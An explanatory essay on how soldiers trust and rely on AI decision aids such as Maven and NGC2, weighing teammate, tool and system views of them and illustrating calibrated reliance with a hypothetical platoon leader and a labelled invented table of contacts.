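# Treating an AI Decision Aid as a Teammate: Trust and Reliance in Tactical Military Units

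## What are AI decision aids, and what does it mean to trust one?

An AI decision aid is a system that gives a person information or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Armed forces use them to pick out vehicles in drone video, merge reports from many sensors onto one map, summarise intelligence and draft plans. A drone that chooses and attacks a target without a further human order is not a decision aid, even if it runs much of the same software.

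Military officials and researchers often describe AI decision aids as soldiers' teammates or partners. The description matters if it changes how readily soldiers act on what an aid shows them. They may kill civilians or friendly troops if they follow a wrong label, or be killed themselves if they ignore a correct one. Finding out whether the description has this effect requires knowing what the aids do in a unit and what researchers measure when they study trust.

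### Who decides in a tactical unit

A tactical unit fights or directly supports fighting. It can be as small as a four-soldier team or as large as a brigade of several thousand, together with its staff. A person holds authority over the unit. Under US Army doctrine, command and control means that a designated commander has authority over the unit's forces and directs them towards the mission, according to the U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*. Commanders also leave decisions to subordinates where the situation suits, which the Army calls mission command. Lieutenants and sergeants therefore often have to judge for themselves whether to trust a decision aid's output.

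At battalion and brigade level, a staff of officers and sergeants gathers information, works out options and recommends one to the commander, who makes the decision. Operators fly the drones, watch the sensor feeds and enter the reports that everyone else depends on. A platoon has thirty or forty soldiers under a lieutenant and a senior sergeant. It has no staff, so its leader assesses the information and works out the options alone, sometimes under fire.

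Suppose a platoon leader is watching a road junction near a village. A small drone sends video to her tablet, and software draws a red box around one of four vehicles and labels it hostile. She can ask for artillery, study the picture again, send two soldiers to look, or do nothing. The decision is hers, but the box will tend to draw her attention to that vehicle.

The same thing happens along a longer chain in artillery targeting. *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (Bailey and Walker, 2026) describes how the US 4th Infantry Division now passes targets to its artillery. Each forward observer, a soldier who finds targets for the guns, carries a device that feeds the division's main system. Algorithms determine which data from the device should go onto the shared map and into the artillery software. A fire support officer then sends the mission to the guns. People make the decisions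 in this chain, but the officer relies on what the algorithms passed along and may never know what they left out.

### Two current systems

The Maven Smart System grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project to find objects in drone video. The government owns it and the company Palantir develops it. It combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps so that an analyst or commander can work from one screen (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The Pentagon's AI chief has said that it replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a 2026 commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, also lists tools that identify and track objects, generate and compare plans, match weapons to targets, estimate collateral damage and assess a strike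 afterwards.

A Pentagon official told Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Another official said it helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the American air campaign against Iran, its best-known use. Large headquarters did that work, so it is poor evidence of how a rifle company would use the system. Tactical use is newer. In October 2026 the Marine Corps announced a licence that opens Maven to Marines at any echelon. It had already replaced its manual situation reports with a Maven application, so many junior leaders may well first use Maven to fill in a form. Terrill reports that some 5,500 Marines used the system in the month before an August training summit, but this figure does not separate platoons from headquarters.

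Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the US Army's attempt to give every level from the individual soldier to the corps the same data. The Army previously ran separate systems for artillery, logistics and airspace, but NGC2 puts their data in one place for applications to use (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*, 2026). At a July 2026 exercise at Fort Irwin, California, Axios reporters saw the platform combine more than 40 applications in a single interface, and soldiers carried tablets that showed friendly forces, vehicles and buildings in real time (*How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026). NGC2's AI tools help to recognise targets, predict supply needs and plan missions. The main benefit for staff is spending less time sorting data, while the commander mainly benefits from a list of candidate targets. *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command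 and control* (Heininger, 2025) describes models that review sensor data and nominate targets, after which the commander reviews the information and decides whether to order fire.

NGC2 had mixed results among tactical troops at Fort Irwin, where about 10,000 soldiers took part and a reporter spent four days for DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026). The troops liked the live location tracking and some of the AI applications, but hardware overheated, connections dropped and applications did not show all the data they needed. The Army nonetheless ended the prototype phase there and chose I Corps headquarters as the next recipient. *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026) reports that in October the Army awarded nine companies $93.6 million for a year's work on further applications. *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander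 says* (Ceder, 2026) quotes the general in charge of fielding the system as saying that how fast other units get it depends on money.

A large headquarters has ample computing power and storage, but "down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story," an Army project manager told Heininger. A platoon's tablet may therefore run a smaller model on less data than the division's servers do, with the same product name and icons. Experience with the aid at division is a weak guide to how far a platoon should rely on it.

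### Classifiers and language models

The software that drew the red box is a classifier, which sorts each input into one of a fixed set of categories. Engineers collect images, label each one correctly, and adjust the model until its outputs match the labels. Given a new image, the model computes a score for each category, and the screen shows a label if its score passes a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more real targets. To test the model, engineers show it new images whose correct labels they know and count its mistakes. Soldiers can do a rougher test in the field by walking up to the vehicle to see whether the label was right.

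So the output can be checked in principle, but the check is only as good as the labels and the test conditions. At an exercise in Colorado in late 2025, Major General Patrick Ellis, commander of the 4th Infantry Division, said his soldiers had spent a week training models to recognise old vehicles on the firing range as tanks (U.S. Army, *Next Generation Command and Control*, 2025, press briefing transcript). The label "tank" then generated a fire mission. This is sensible on a range, where the gunners want to hit the wrecks, but in a war a model trained this way might also label a burnt-out hull as a tank. The label would be correct by the standard of the training data, and the battery would waste its shells. ExecutiveGov reported that Ellis also said the models did well on single targets and that recognising several at once would be tested later.

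Calling a vehicle "hostile" claims more than calling it a "tank". A camera can capture a vehicle's shape, but much less about whose it is and almost nothing about what the crew intends to do next. The platoon leader should therefore read the label "hostile" narrowly, as meaning that the image resembles a type of vehicle the enemy uses. If both armies drive that type, or if the village has a tractor with a similar outline, she has to judge for herself whether the vehicle is hostile.

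A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, based on patterns in an enormous body of earlier text. A staff can ask one to propose a course of action, the military term for a candidate plan, or to judge what the enemy intends. Officers can check parts of the answer, such as whether a bridge will bear the vehicles that the plan sends across it, but they have no known correct answer against which to check the whole plan. The unit carries out one plan and never learns how the others would have gone, and the enemy may change its intentions because of what the unit does. A platoon leader can form a fair idea of how often the classifier errs over fifty vehicles, but a battalion commander will learn very little about the model from five plans. The commander's trust therefore has to rest on other things, such as how well the text reads or whether the operations officer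 agrees with it.

The RUSI commentary similarly distinguishes predictive from generative models and warns that generative models "might have a poor understanding of nuanced military policy". It also cites reports that US forces used Claude, Anthropic's language model, inside Maven for targeting in Iran. One screen can therefore show both kinds of output, and users may not be able to tell from its appearance that a predictive box has a measurable error rate but the generated paragraph beside it does not.

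### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Most research on automation starts from a definition of trust that the engineers John Lee and Katrina See published in 2004. As quoted in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), trust is "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation involves uncertainty and vulnerability. Both conditions matter. If the platoon leader can plainly see an enemy tank through her binoculars, there is no uncertainty, and she doesn't need to trust the label. If she is clicking through pictures in a classroom, she may feel confident in the label, but she is hardly vulnerable because she has little to lose.

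Some defence writing defines trust more narrowly. *Trusted Partners*, an issue brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines it as confidence in the reliability of a system's conclusions and in its ability to do its tasks (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021). Leaving vulnerability out of the definition makes trust easier to study in a laboratory, but it is also a reason to be cautious about applying laboratory results to people under fire.

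An aid's trustworthiness consists of the properties that would make trust in it warranted: how often it is right, in what conditions, and whether it fails in ways a user can foresee. Two platoons with identical tablets have equally trustworthy aids, but they may trust them very differently if one platoon saw its aid fail last week. Konaev and her co-authors make the same point by quoting a 2017 report by the Center for Naval Analyses: "trust is not an innate trait of the system." They also describe a common way of dividing trust by its origin, which can be a person's general inclination to trust machines, the situation, or experience with the system. A survey of 18,000 adults found that younger people trusted AI more than older people did. Konaev and her co-authors point out that if this is an effect of age and not of generation, younger service members and their older commanders may go on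 seeing the same aid differently.

Reliance is what a person does with the aid's advice, whether that is following, checking or rejecting it. Trust is one of several influences on reliance. In Lee and See's framework, as the National Academies summarise it, trust combines with self-confidence and other attitudes to form an intention, and workload and the demands of the task then help shape what the person does. A platoon leader under mortar fire may act on the aid's label despite half distrusting it, because she has no time to check. When she does have time, she may check the label even if she trusts the aid completely.

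Research on trust in AI decision aids is hard to interpret because studies measure different things. Some researchers ask people how much they trust a system, others record whether people take its advice, and a few measure brain activity or facial expressions. The National Academies committee observed that many studies treat reliance or compliance as trust. However, a higher trust score does not establish that soldiers would follow an aid more often. Even when a study finds that they do, whether they should depends on calibration, the match between a person's trust and the aid's performance.

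### Relying too much and too little

Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley's 1997 article on how people use automation gave the field its basic terms for errors in that use. Misuse is relying on automation when it does not deserve it. Disuse is switching off, ignoring or underusing automation that would have helped. If the platoon leader calls for fire on every red box, she misuses the aid. If she turns the boxes off after one false alarm and then drives past a vehicle that the aid would have detected, that is disuse.

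Both terms describe behaviour without specifying its cause. One cause of misuse is automation bias, the tendency to follow wrong automated advice or to miss a problem because the automation did not flag it. Psychologists who studied airline cockpits in the 1990s, including Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, distinguished two kinds of resulting error. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice despite contradictory evidence. For example, the aid marks an ambulance as hostile, and the platoon leader asks for artillery even though the video shows the red crescent on the ambulance's side. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem that the aid failed to flag, such as when the aid does not mark an armoured vehicle under a camouflage net and the platoon leader does not search the treeline because no box has appeared there.

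Omission is the easier of the two to overlook, because there is no advice to remember. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, write that automation bias replaces judgement with deference. Their subject is strategic command, but the description also fits the ambulance case. It fits the treeline case less well, because there was no recommendation to defer to. She had let the aid take over the searching, perhaps without noticing.

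Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject algorithmic advice even when it is right or better than one's own judgement. The term comes from experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published in 2015. People who had watched an algorithm make forecasting mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. The participants were civilians with small sums at stake, so the experiments don't show how common algorithm aversion is among soldiers.

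To show automation bias, one has to show that the user had better evidence, or could have got it, and let the aid override it. A bad outcome is not enough by itself. If the aid has been right nineteen times in twenty, the light is failing and a platoon leader cannot check its advice, following it may be reasonable even if it ends badly. Disuse does not by itself prove algorithm aversion either. Axios reported that some soldiers at Fort Irwin kept maps on whiteboards as a backup to their new tablets because they were still learning to use them. An earlier version of the software had required long passwords, which troops had to type in combat gloves inside moving vehicles. People who avoid a device for that reason may have no opinion about algorithms.

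### "Teammate" and "trusted partner" in US defence language

The military first used the language of teams for machines that move. US Army aviators called the pairing of helicopters with drones "manned-unmanned teaming" well before the current wave of AI. Around 2015, Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, made human-machine teaming a theme of the Pentagon's plan to keep its technological lead over China and Russia. He meant both robots that fight alongside people and software that helps people decide, and the term has covered both ever since.

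In 2021, Konaev and her co-authors described the US military's vision as one of machines that serve as "trusted partners to human operators" and not only as tools. Their examples include drones that fly with fighter jets and trucks that follow a crewed vehicle in a convoy, but they also apply the vision to decision-support software with no body or visible identity. They add that today's systems are "still largely tools and not true teammates". Other researchers dispute this judgement from both sides. The Army's own accounts of NGC2 mostly use the plainer words "tools" and "applications". In an article from DVIDS, the US military's media service, a retired general insists that AI is there to assist the commander, not to replace him.

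Descriptions of US military research rarely mention trust, even though it may be what turns a tool into a partner. CSET reviewed these descriptions and found the word "trust" in 18 of 789 research components on autonomy and in 11 of 287 on AI, or roughly two and four per cent. The count misses research that bears on trust without using the word, such as a project on operator workload, and it predates the systems that soldiers carry now. CSET's explanation for the low numbers is still persuasive. It says that trust is hard to measure and that research on it had not kept up with machine learning, so defence laboratories preferred to "build trust into the system" by making it more transparent, explainable and reliable. For the convoy truck, this means software that can answer a soldier who asks what the truck will do if it meets an obstacle. Such features improve the machine, but they do not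 guarantee that a replacement who joined the platoon yesterday will trust it to the right degree, or that the platoon will still do so in different terrain.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had varied aims when it addressed trust directly. Its Squad X programme, which paired infantry squads with ground robots and drones, ran experiments in early 2019 and concluded that the AI should be part of mission planning and rehearsal, so that soldiers could "wrestle with how to trust AI" before they depended on it. Another programme pitted an AI pilot against an experienced F-16 pilot in simulated dogfights, and its manager said the contest was "all about increasing trust in AI". By Lee and See's definition, an increase in trust is a change in the pilots' attitude, and whether it is an improvement depends on how good the software is and how much the pilots already trusted it.

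## Is an AI decision aid a teammate, a tool or part of a larger system?

CSET judges that military AI systems are still largely tools, which implies a standard for teammates that they don't meet. Researchers disagree about what that standard should be. Some would count software as a teammate once it has its own role and it and the soldiers depend on each other's work. Others reply that nobody can hold software responsible for anything, so it cannot be a teammate however well it performs, and engineers should design it as equipment. Still others think this is the wrong argument to have, because the outcome of a battle depends on how people, machines and procedures work together. The answer affects what engineers build and whom an army blames when a recommended plan goes wrong.

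### The teammate view

The National Academies report gives the fullest defence of the teammate view. It takes its definition from the psychology of human teams, in which a team is a group whose members depend on one another in pursuing a common goal. An infantry soldier relies heavily on a gun, a helmet and a map, but these are not members of the team, because they have no interdependent capabilities and no shared understanding of the task. The definition also excludes some groups of people, such as five soldiers who report separately to an officer and each get separate orders. Team members do not all have to be human, since armed forces have long worked with birds, dogs and sea mammals.

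By this definition, an AI system joins a team when it takes on a role with responsibilities and works interdependently with the other members. The National Academies committee says the system need not resemble a person, and considers it misleading to give AI human-like features. It also says that being a team member doesn't give the system authority. A navigator, for example, is a full member of the crew even if the pilot makes all the final decisions. The committee thinks working animals may be a better comparison than human colleagues. A search dog does one narrow task far better than its handler, but the handler makes the decisions, and nobody expects the dog to search as a person would.

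O'Neill, a psychologist at the University of Calgary, and colleagues use a stricter definition in *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research*, a review they undertook because researchers were using the language of teams for ordinary automation. Their definition requires each person and machine to have a distinct role and to be recognized as a member of the team. They found 76 empirical studies that fit. Teams that included a machine tended to perform worse than all-human teams, but training the people and the machine to work as a team consistently helped. The studies are weak evidence about soldiers, because all of them took place in laboratories, with student teams doing simulated tasks that had few consequences. O'Neill also concedes that the studies did not always establish whether participants saw the machine as a team member, which his own definition requires. They may well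 not have, since Kargarnovin and colleagues (2026) report in *From testbeds to high-stakes work* that people at work tend to view AI as a subordinate and not as a true teammate.

The best argument for the teammate view is that it directs attention to failures that a test of the machine alone would miss. The National Academies committee describes experiments in which software filled one of three positions in a crew controlling a remotely piloted aircraft. The software exchanged messages with the two people well enough, but it did not send information before they needed it, so they had to ask, and the crew took longer to process each target. The people then adopted the same pattern, and coordination broke down across the whole crew. An engineer checking each of the software's messages separately might have found little wrong.

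In *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams*, Ryseff (2024), an analyst at the research institute RAND, makes a similar argument about what to build. He imagines a model that looks for roadside bombs. Engineers will find it easiest to train the model on badly hidden bombs, and it will then score well in tests, but soldiers can already see those bombs. A model that finds far fewer bombs is more useful to the patrol if soldiers would have missed every one it finds. Ryseff accepts the word "team" but insists that people must remain the dominant partner.

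Some supporters of the teammate view go further and ask that people and machine adjust to each other over time. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, turn this idea into a mathematical model of one operator and one AI system. The model tracks six quantities as they change: the operator's expertise and mental workload, the AI's competence, the awareness that the two share, the operator's trust, and the authority delegated to the AI. Authority changes at the rate

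dU/dt = k₁T + k₂S − k₃σ

where U is the AI's authority, T is trust, S is shared awareness and σ is the uncertainty of the environment. The three constants determine how strongly each influence acts. Trust and shared awareness push authority up, and uncertainty pulls it down. With the starting values that Maathuis and Cools chose, the rate is 0.45 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.18, so authority begins by rising.

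Maathuis and Cools ran their model on an invented strike against an air-defence network in a coastal city, where operator and AI had to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. For the first half hour, expertise, shared awareness and trust all improved, and the AI's authority rose slowly. Trust then collapsed too quickly for the oversight rules to lower that authority gradually, so it fell abruptly. The plan passed the proportionality test for only 44 per cent of the period. The simulation is a useful warning that mutual adjustment can go into reverse. It provides no evidence of how real operators behave, because no people took part and the results follow from equations that Maathuis and Cools wrote. Their AI also has some authority of its own, unlike a decision aid.

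Critics of the teammate view reply that its definition is too broad. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 54 experiments from 53 papers by how the team members depended on each other, who led and how they communicated. In the largest group, which had 18 experiments, one AI system advised one person, who made the decision. The person could have done the whole task alone, and Hughes and Habli find it hard to say what makes the AI in these experiments more than a tool. They note that, with some generosity, one could describe a car or a calculator as interdependent with its user. If a teammate had to have unique capabilities and people had to perceive it as a teammate, 25 of the 54 experiments would no longer count as studies of teams. Quandt (2023) makes the related complaint that the National Academies report lacks a theory of how the separate abilities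 of people and machines turn into joint action.

The objection is serious for decision aids, because a decision aid is one system advising one person who decides. The committee admits that the AI of 2022 fell substantially short of the criteria for an effective teammate, but defends the word "teammate" as a goal for designers. Designers may need such a goal, but the word poorly describes equipment that soldiers already carry.

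### The tool view

In *Hitting the Books*, an extract from his 2021 book *Human-Centered AI*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that many designers assume people should deal with machines as they deal with each other. These designers never consider an alternative to human teamwork, he says, and repeated failures have not put them off. He has long held this position, and in Issues in Science and Technology's *Human-Centered AI* he recalls debating Pattie Maes of MIT in 1997. Maes wanted software agents that would take the initiative based on their users' interests, while Shneiderman wanted software that users could understand and control.

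Shneiderman proposes other models for designers to copy. A "supertool", such as the controls of a digital camera, does difficult work automatically while the user decides what to do with it. A "tele-bot", such as a Mars rover or a surgical robot, extends a person's reach. "Active appliances" include dishwashers and heart pacemakers. He argues that a system can be highly automated while its user keeps a great deal of control, so he does not want less automation. A designer who followed Shneiderman might let the platoon leader lower the threshold for the red boxes on her tablet when she is worried about an ambush, and raise it when false alarms are distracting her. A designer building a teammate might have the software adjust the threshold by itself.

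Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued in 2007 that robots would fail as teammates because they lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, which would lead people to distrust them and reject them from the team. The point about mental models is somewhat weaker now that a language model can describe what each officer on a staff needs to know. But the software still has nothing at stake. When a lieutenant recommends a route through a minefield, his soldiers take it seriously partly because they know he may have to walk it himself.

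The strongest argument for the tool view is about accountability. As Shneiderman puts it, only people are legally and morally liable, so an aid cannot take its share of the responsibility when a shared decision goes wrong. In a 2019 article on "moral crumple zones", Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of a highly automated system tends to absorb the blame for a failure, even if the operator had little real control over what happened. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. If an army calls an aid a teammate, soldiers may reasonably suppose that it shares responsibility, but an inquiry after a failed attack will be able to question only people.

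Elish's argument also raises a problem for the tool view. If the aid is only equipment, then whoever used it is responsible for the result, which is how an operator ends up as the crumple zone. Suppose a fire support officer has ten seconds to approve a target and can't see the data behind it. He is in control under the procedure, but he can't do much with that control. Shneiderman would answer that this is a badly designed tool, because a good one would have given the officer the means to check. That is a fair answer, but it makes accountability depend on the design and the time available, and calling the aid a tool doesn't ensure that either is adequate.

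Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues (2023) offer the best reply to the tool view in *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*. They say that critics confuse whether a person sees the AI as a teammate with whether the person and the AI together produce something that nobody can divide into separate contributions. They call the latter property "teamness". It can be present even when nobody thinks of the software as a colleague. A user who says "please" to the software may still regard it as an object. Their example is a 2005 chess tournament in which amateurs working with computers beat grandmasters, which did not require the amateurs to believe that their computers were friends.

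This reply refutes the claim that a machine can never be part of a team in the researchers' sense. The accountability objection doesn't settle that question either, because a search dog can be part of a team without being held accountable for its mistakes. But armies use the word "teammate" with soldiers, who don't have the researchers' definition in mind and expect a teammate to share the danger and admit mistakes. Cohen and colleagues accept that warnings about misleading expectations are "not unfounded". It takes experiments to find out whether the label changes what people do.

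### The system view

In 2004 Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues published ten challenges for making automation a "team player". The National Academies committee lists Klein and Woods among the writers who share Shneiderman's doubts about the teammate view, although their title sounds supportive of it. The challenges describe what any person or machine must do to take part in joint work. Participants have to keep to a basic compact, a mostly unspoken agreement to work towards a shared goal and to repair coordination when it fails. They must be able to model each other's intentions, predict each other and direct each other. They have to make their own state and intentions plain, and read the signals that others give. They also need to renegotiate goals, plan together, manage each other's attention and limit the effort that coordination takes.

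Most of these are relations between participants, so an engineer cannot establish them by inspecting the software. For example, a planning aid may be predictable to the captain who has used it for a year but baffling to her replacement. This is the starting point of the system view, which means judging people, tools and procedures as a whole.

In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026), who heads strategic research at the US Army War College, applies the idea to the Army's new command systems, including NGC2. He accepts reliability as the test for a classifier but not for a model that writes plans, because even the outcome may not show whether a plan was good. A failed plan may have been the best available, and a successful one may have relied on a spurious pattern in the data. Pfaff uses the economists John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer that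 more data and computing power can help find, and mysteries, which have no objectively correct solution. He considers enemy intent a mystery.

Pfaff also thinks reliability can be harmful. He cites John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI may be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention to a system that rarely fails and lose the skills they would need if it did. A staff could therefore become worse at planning after switching to more accurate planning software, and nobody would detect the decline by testing the software.

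Pfaff proposes asking how well the whole human-machine system fits its environment. Representational fit is whether the system picks up the relevant facts and presents them intelligibly without overloading people. Inferential fit is whether people and machines together arrive at plausible explanations that suit the situation and help someone act. Adaptive fit is whether decisions come in time and whether their results lead the staff to revise its understanding of the situation. A battalion headquarters could have a very accurate map but poor adaptive fit if it kept to its first account of the enemy while contradictory reports piled up.

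Pfaff concludes that an army should not treat a model as a staff officer. The comparison leads a commander to ask whether the model's estimate is accurate, as he would with an intelligence officer's, when he should ask whether his headquarters as a whole understands the situation. Pfaff adds that soldiers already judge combat units this way, by whether infantry, artillery and supply work together where they have to fight rather than by how well one component scores.

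The best objection to the system view is that fit is much harder to measure than accuracy. Pfaff wants commanders to assess fit over repeated decision cycles and look for drift, but a battalion at war carries out too few major plans to reveal much. Although he writes that predators do not have to catch all their prey, "just enough to survive", a battalion that loses a company in one failed attack may not get enough further attempts to learn from it. Good overall results can also hide a poor aid, because an experienced staff may quietly correct it for months. The headquarters will then appear to fit its environment well until those officers are posted elsewhere. Advice to consider the whole system is also of little use to a captain who has to accept or reject one recommendation tonight.

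Pfaff's defenders can answer that exercises supply the missing repetitions, and that an army can test both the software and the headquarters. That seems right. Testing the software alone takes few resources and catches some faults early, but it can't replace watching a staff use it.

### A planning aid in a battalion headquarters

In a hypothetical case, a battalion of several hundred soldiers has orders to seize a bridge before dawn. Its staff uses a language model that has the brigade's order, the map, recent intelligence reports and the state of each company. The model proposes three courses of action and recommends crossing the river at a ford to the south. The operations officer, a major, will take a recommendation to the battalion commander, who decides.

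Whether the aid shares the staff's goal depends on what "share" means. The major can type in the mission and the commander's wish to keep the bridge intact for the brigade's tanks, and the aid will produce plans that serve both. That may be enough for the National Academies committee, which asks only that members' goals align and not conflict. But the trust chapter of the committee's report warns against assuming shared goals in a fast-moving fight. An AI system may draw on more information than its users have, and they may then distrust its good advice because it serves a wider purpose than theirs. The aid can also have less information than the staff, so it meets the criterion of a shared goal only as far as they keep it up to date. If the brigade commander changes the mission over the radio, everyone in the tent hears him, but the aid will continue to plan for the old mission until somebody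 types in the new one.

Teammates need to be able to predict each other, and on this criterion the aid falls well short of a colleague who has worked in the same tent for a year. After a dozen exercises, the major may have learned that the aid likes concealed routes and allows too little time for vehicles to cross water. The next software update could make that knowledge out of date, or a small change in how she words the request could produce a different plan. The aid would also have to anticipate what each officer needs. A current language model may well provide the depth of the ford before the intelligence officer asks for it, which the software in the aircraft experiments did not do. It is much less likely to anticipate that this particular officer, after two days without sleep, will skip the annex where the depth appears. The committee thought that members of the best teams need this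 day-to-day knowledge of each other, and that building it into AI was probably too optimistic a goal.

The aid does best on directability, or how easily it can be directed. The major can tell it to plan again without the ford, and it will produce a new plan in minutes without argument. But in the literature the committee cites, directability also includes the teammate's influence on the commander. If the commander asked for a frontal attack across open ground, a good captain would object before she started writing the plan. An aid that wrote the plan without objecting would be easy to direct but would leave the commander worse off than the captain would.

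Common ground is the mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that let participants act together. The aid has what the staff has written down. Nobody has written down that one company commander took over last week, or that the engineers have been wary since they lost a vehicle at a similar ford in training. Ryseff thinks a great deal of military knowledge is tacit in this way. He writes that an AI system may find a battalion of enemy vehicles in an image but will not understand why their commander put them there. The staff, in turn, may not know whether last night's patrol report reached the aid. Common ground requires each side to know what the other has, so the aid meets this criterion only in part.

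Accountability is the simplest of the five criteria, because the aid does not meet it at all. The battalion commander answers for the order, and no investigation can discipline the software. The person most at risk of undeserved blame is probably the junior captain who ran the aid at three in the morning and passed on its recommendation, rather than the commander. A prior agreement among the staff about who checks which parts of a plan would protect her, and keeping up that habit depends on the commander's leadership.

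The aid therefore clearly meets only one of the five criteria, and does so in a way that has drawbacks, so calling it a teammate is an overstatement. The tool view is right about who must answer for the plan. But if the army tested the aid only as a tool, with a standard set of planning problems and expert graders, it would miss failures such as the unsent patrol report and the skipped annex. Those failures show up when a real staff works through the night, so it is better to test the headquarters as a whole.

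### What researchers have counted as a team

The vocabulary of research on human-AI teams may mislead anyone looking there for evidence on how such a headquarters performs. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, mapped 419 publications from their titles and abstracts and then read 86 in full. They chose the 86 for variety, in areas where reviewers seemed most likely to compare unlike things. For each one they recorded who worked with the AI, who had authority, who could see its output and what the study measured.

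Based on their titles and abstracts, 74 of the 86 studies looked like core studies, meaning that they offered direct evidence from an identifiable arrangement of people and AI. After a full reading, only 38 of those still did. Of the 36 that dropped out, 16 could help explain a mechanism but could not support the main claim, 12 were theory or background, and eight did not describe the arrangement well enough to identify it. Four other studies did not look like core studies at first but were reclassified as core after a full reading. The studies that dropped out are not necessarily bad, but it would be a mistake to count them as evidence about teams.

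Team terms did little to distinguish studies of one person with an AI system from studies of several people working together. Shi and colleagues found 27 studies of one person with one AI system, and 14 of these described their results in terms such as "teamwork", "coordination" or "team performance". So did 20 of the 23 studies in which several people worked together as peers. In one of their examples, doctors reviewed videos of lesions with and without AI advice. In another, physicians and nurses worked in simulated four-person intensive care teams with an AI agent. A review could include both under "human-AI teaming in medicine", but only the intensive care study involved observing people coordinate with one another.

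These figures describe only the 86 papers, not the whole field, because Shi and colleagues did not choose them at random. Classifying the papers also required judgement. One pair of coders agreed on the type of arrangement in nine of the 16 papers they both read, and another pair agreed in seven of 15. A lead researcher settled the differences. Some of this disagreement probably arose because the papers describe their set-ups vaguely. When four language-model runs, using two different models, all agreed on how to classify a paper from its title and any available abstract, the full text still contradicted them about a third of the time.

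A claim that "AI improves team performance" may rest on studies in which the only team was one person and a screen. Such studies can show that one person decided better or worse with advice, but not that a staff shared information better or that a junior officer became more willing to speak up. "Trust" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to trust in the AI, in a colleague or in the organisation that supplied the software. Hughes and Habli's collection of experiments is just as narrow. In 34 of their 53 papers, one person worked with one AI system, and the settings included video games such as *Overcooked* and *Rocket League*. Only seven papers concerned aviation, the military or space.

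In a headquarters, who can see the AI's output may matter as much as the quality of its advice, but only 20 of the 86 papers in the audit specified this. If the recommendation to use the ford appears only on the major's laptop, she can weigh it privately and ask the intelligence officer for an independent view. If it appears on a large shared screen, the commander has read it before anyone speaks, and a lieutenant who doubts the ford has to contradict advice his seniors may already have accepted. Experiments with one person and one aid are reasonably close to the situation of a platoon leader alone with her tablet, but they leave out the pressure on a junior officer to agree with his seniors.

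## How much should a soldier rely on an aid that is sometimes wrong?

A platoon leader alone with her tablet can't ask anyone for a second opinion, so she has to judge for herself when to act on its labels. Researchers call the goal calibrated trust. How far she should rely on a label depends on the aid's accuracy, but also on the conditions, how well she would do without the aid, how many of the vehicles around her are hostile, and how serious each kind of mistake would be.

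### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* sorts the information that supports trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the aid does, including how often it has been right. The platoon leader has this information if she knows whether last month's red boxes were correct. Process is how the aid works and whether that suits the situation. She has some of this information if she knows that the software compares shapes in a camera image. Purpose is why the designers built the aid and whether the user is using it for that purpose. She has this information if she knows that engineers trained it to find armoured vehicles in open country and never tried it on village traffic.

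People can base their trust in an aid on its record or on how it works, and they infer one from the other. A soldier who knows that the labelling software works from camera images can expect trouble in dust before it has mislabelled anything, while one who has only its record of right and wrong labels has to wait for the mistakes. Lee and See cite research on trust between people which found that trust with a single basis can be quite volatile. This is a problem for language models that write plans, because a staff has little record to go on and few officers can explain how the model reached its answer.

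Trust can match an aid's abilities overall and still be a poor guide in a particular case. Lee and See therefore distinguish calibration, the match between trust and capability, from resolution, how finely trust differentiates levels of capability. With poor resolution, a large change in what the aid can do produces only a small change in trust. They add that trust can be more or less specific. A person may trust one function or the whole system, and that trust may follow changes in the system's capability from moment to moment or only over the long run.

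One unreliable aid can make people trust reliable ones less. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Walliser and colleagues in which participants supervised four simulated drones, each with software that identified targets. In one version, the software was right 70 per cent of the time on one drone and always right on the other three. Participants who were told about this trusted the faulty drone least and checked its images most often. But they also trusted the three flawless drones less, and checked them more, than people whose four drones were all flawless. A platoon with one faulty tablet may likewise waste time checking the good ones.

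### A hundred contacts

Suppose the platoon leader's unit keeps a record of 100 contacts, all vehicles that somebody later identified for certain. The record lists the aid's identification of each vehicle and the platoon leader's own judgment before she looked at the aid. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Clear weather | Dust | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Aid right | 76 | 10 | 86 |
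| Platoon leader right | 64 | 15 | 79 |

If the soldier always follows the aid, she gets 86 contacts right. If she never follows it, she gets 79. If she follows it in clear weather and relies on her own eyes in dust, she gets 76 right in clear weather and 15 in dust, for a total of 91, which is more than with either of the other two approaches.

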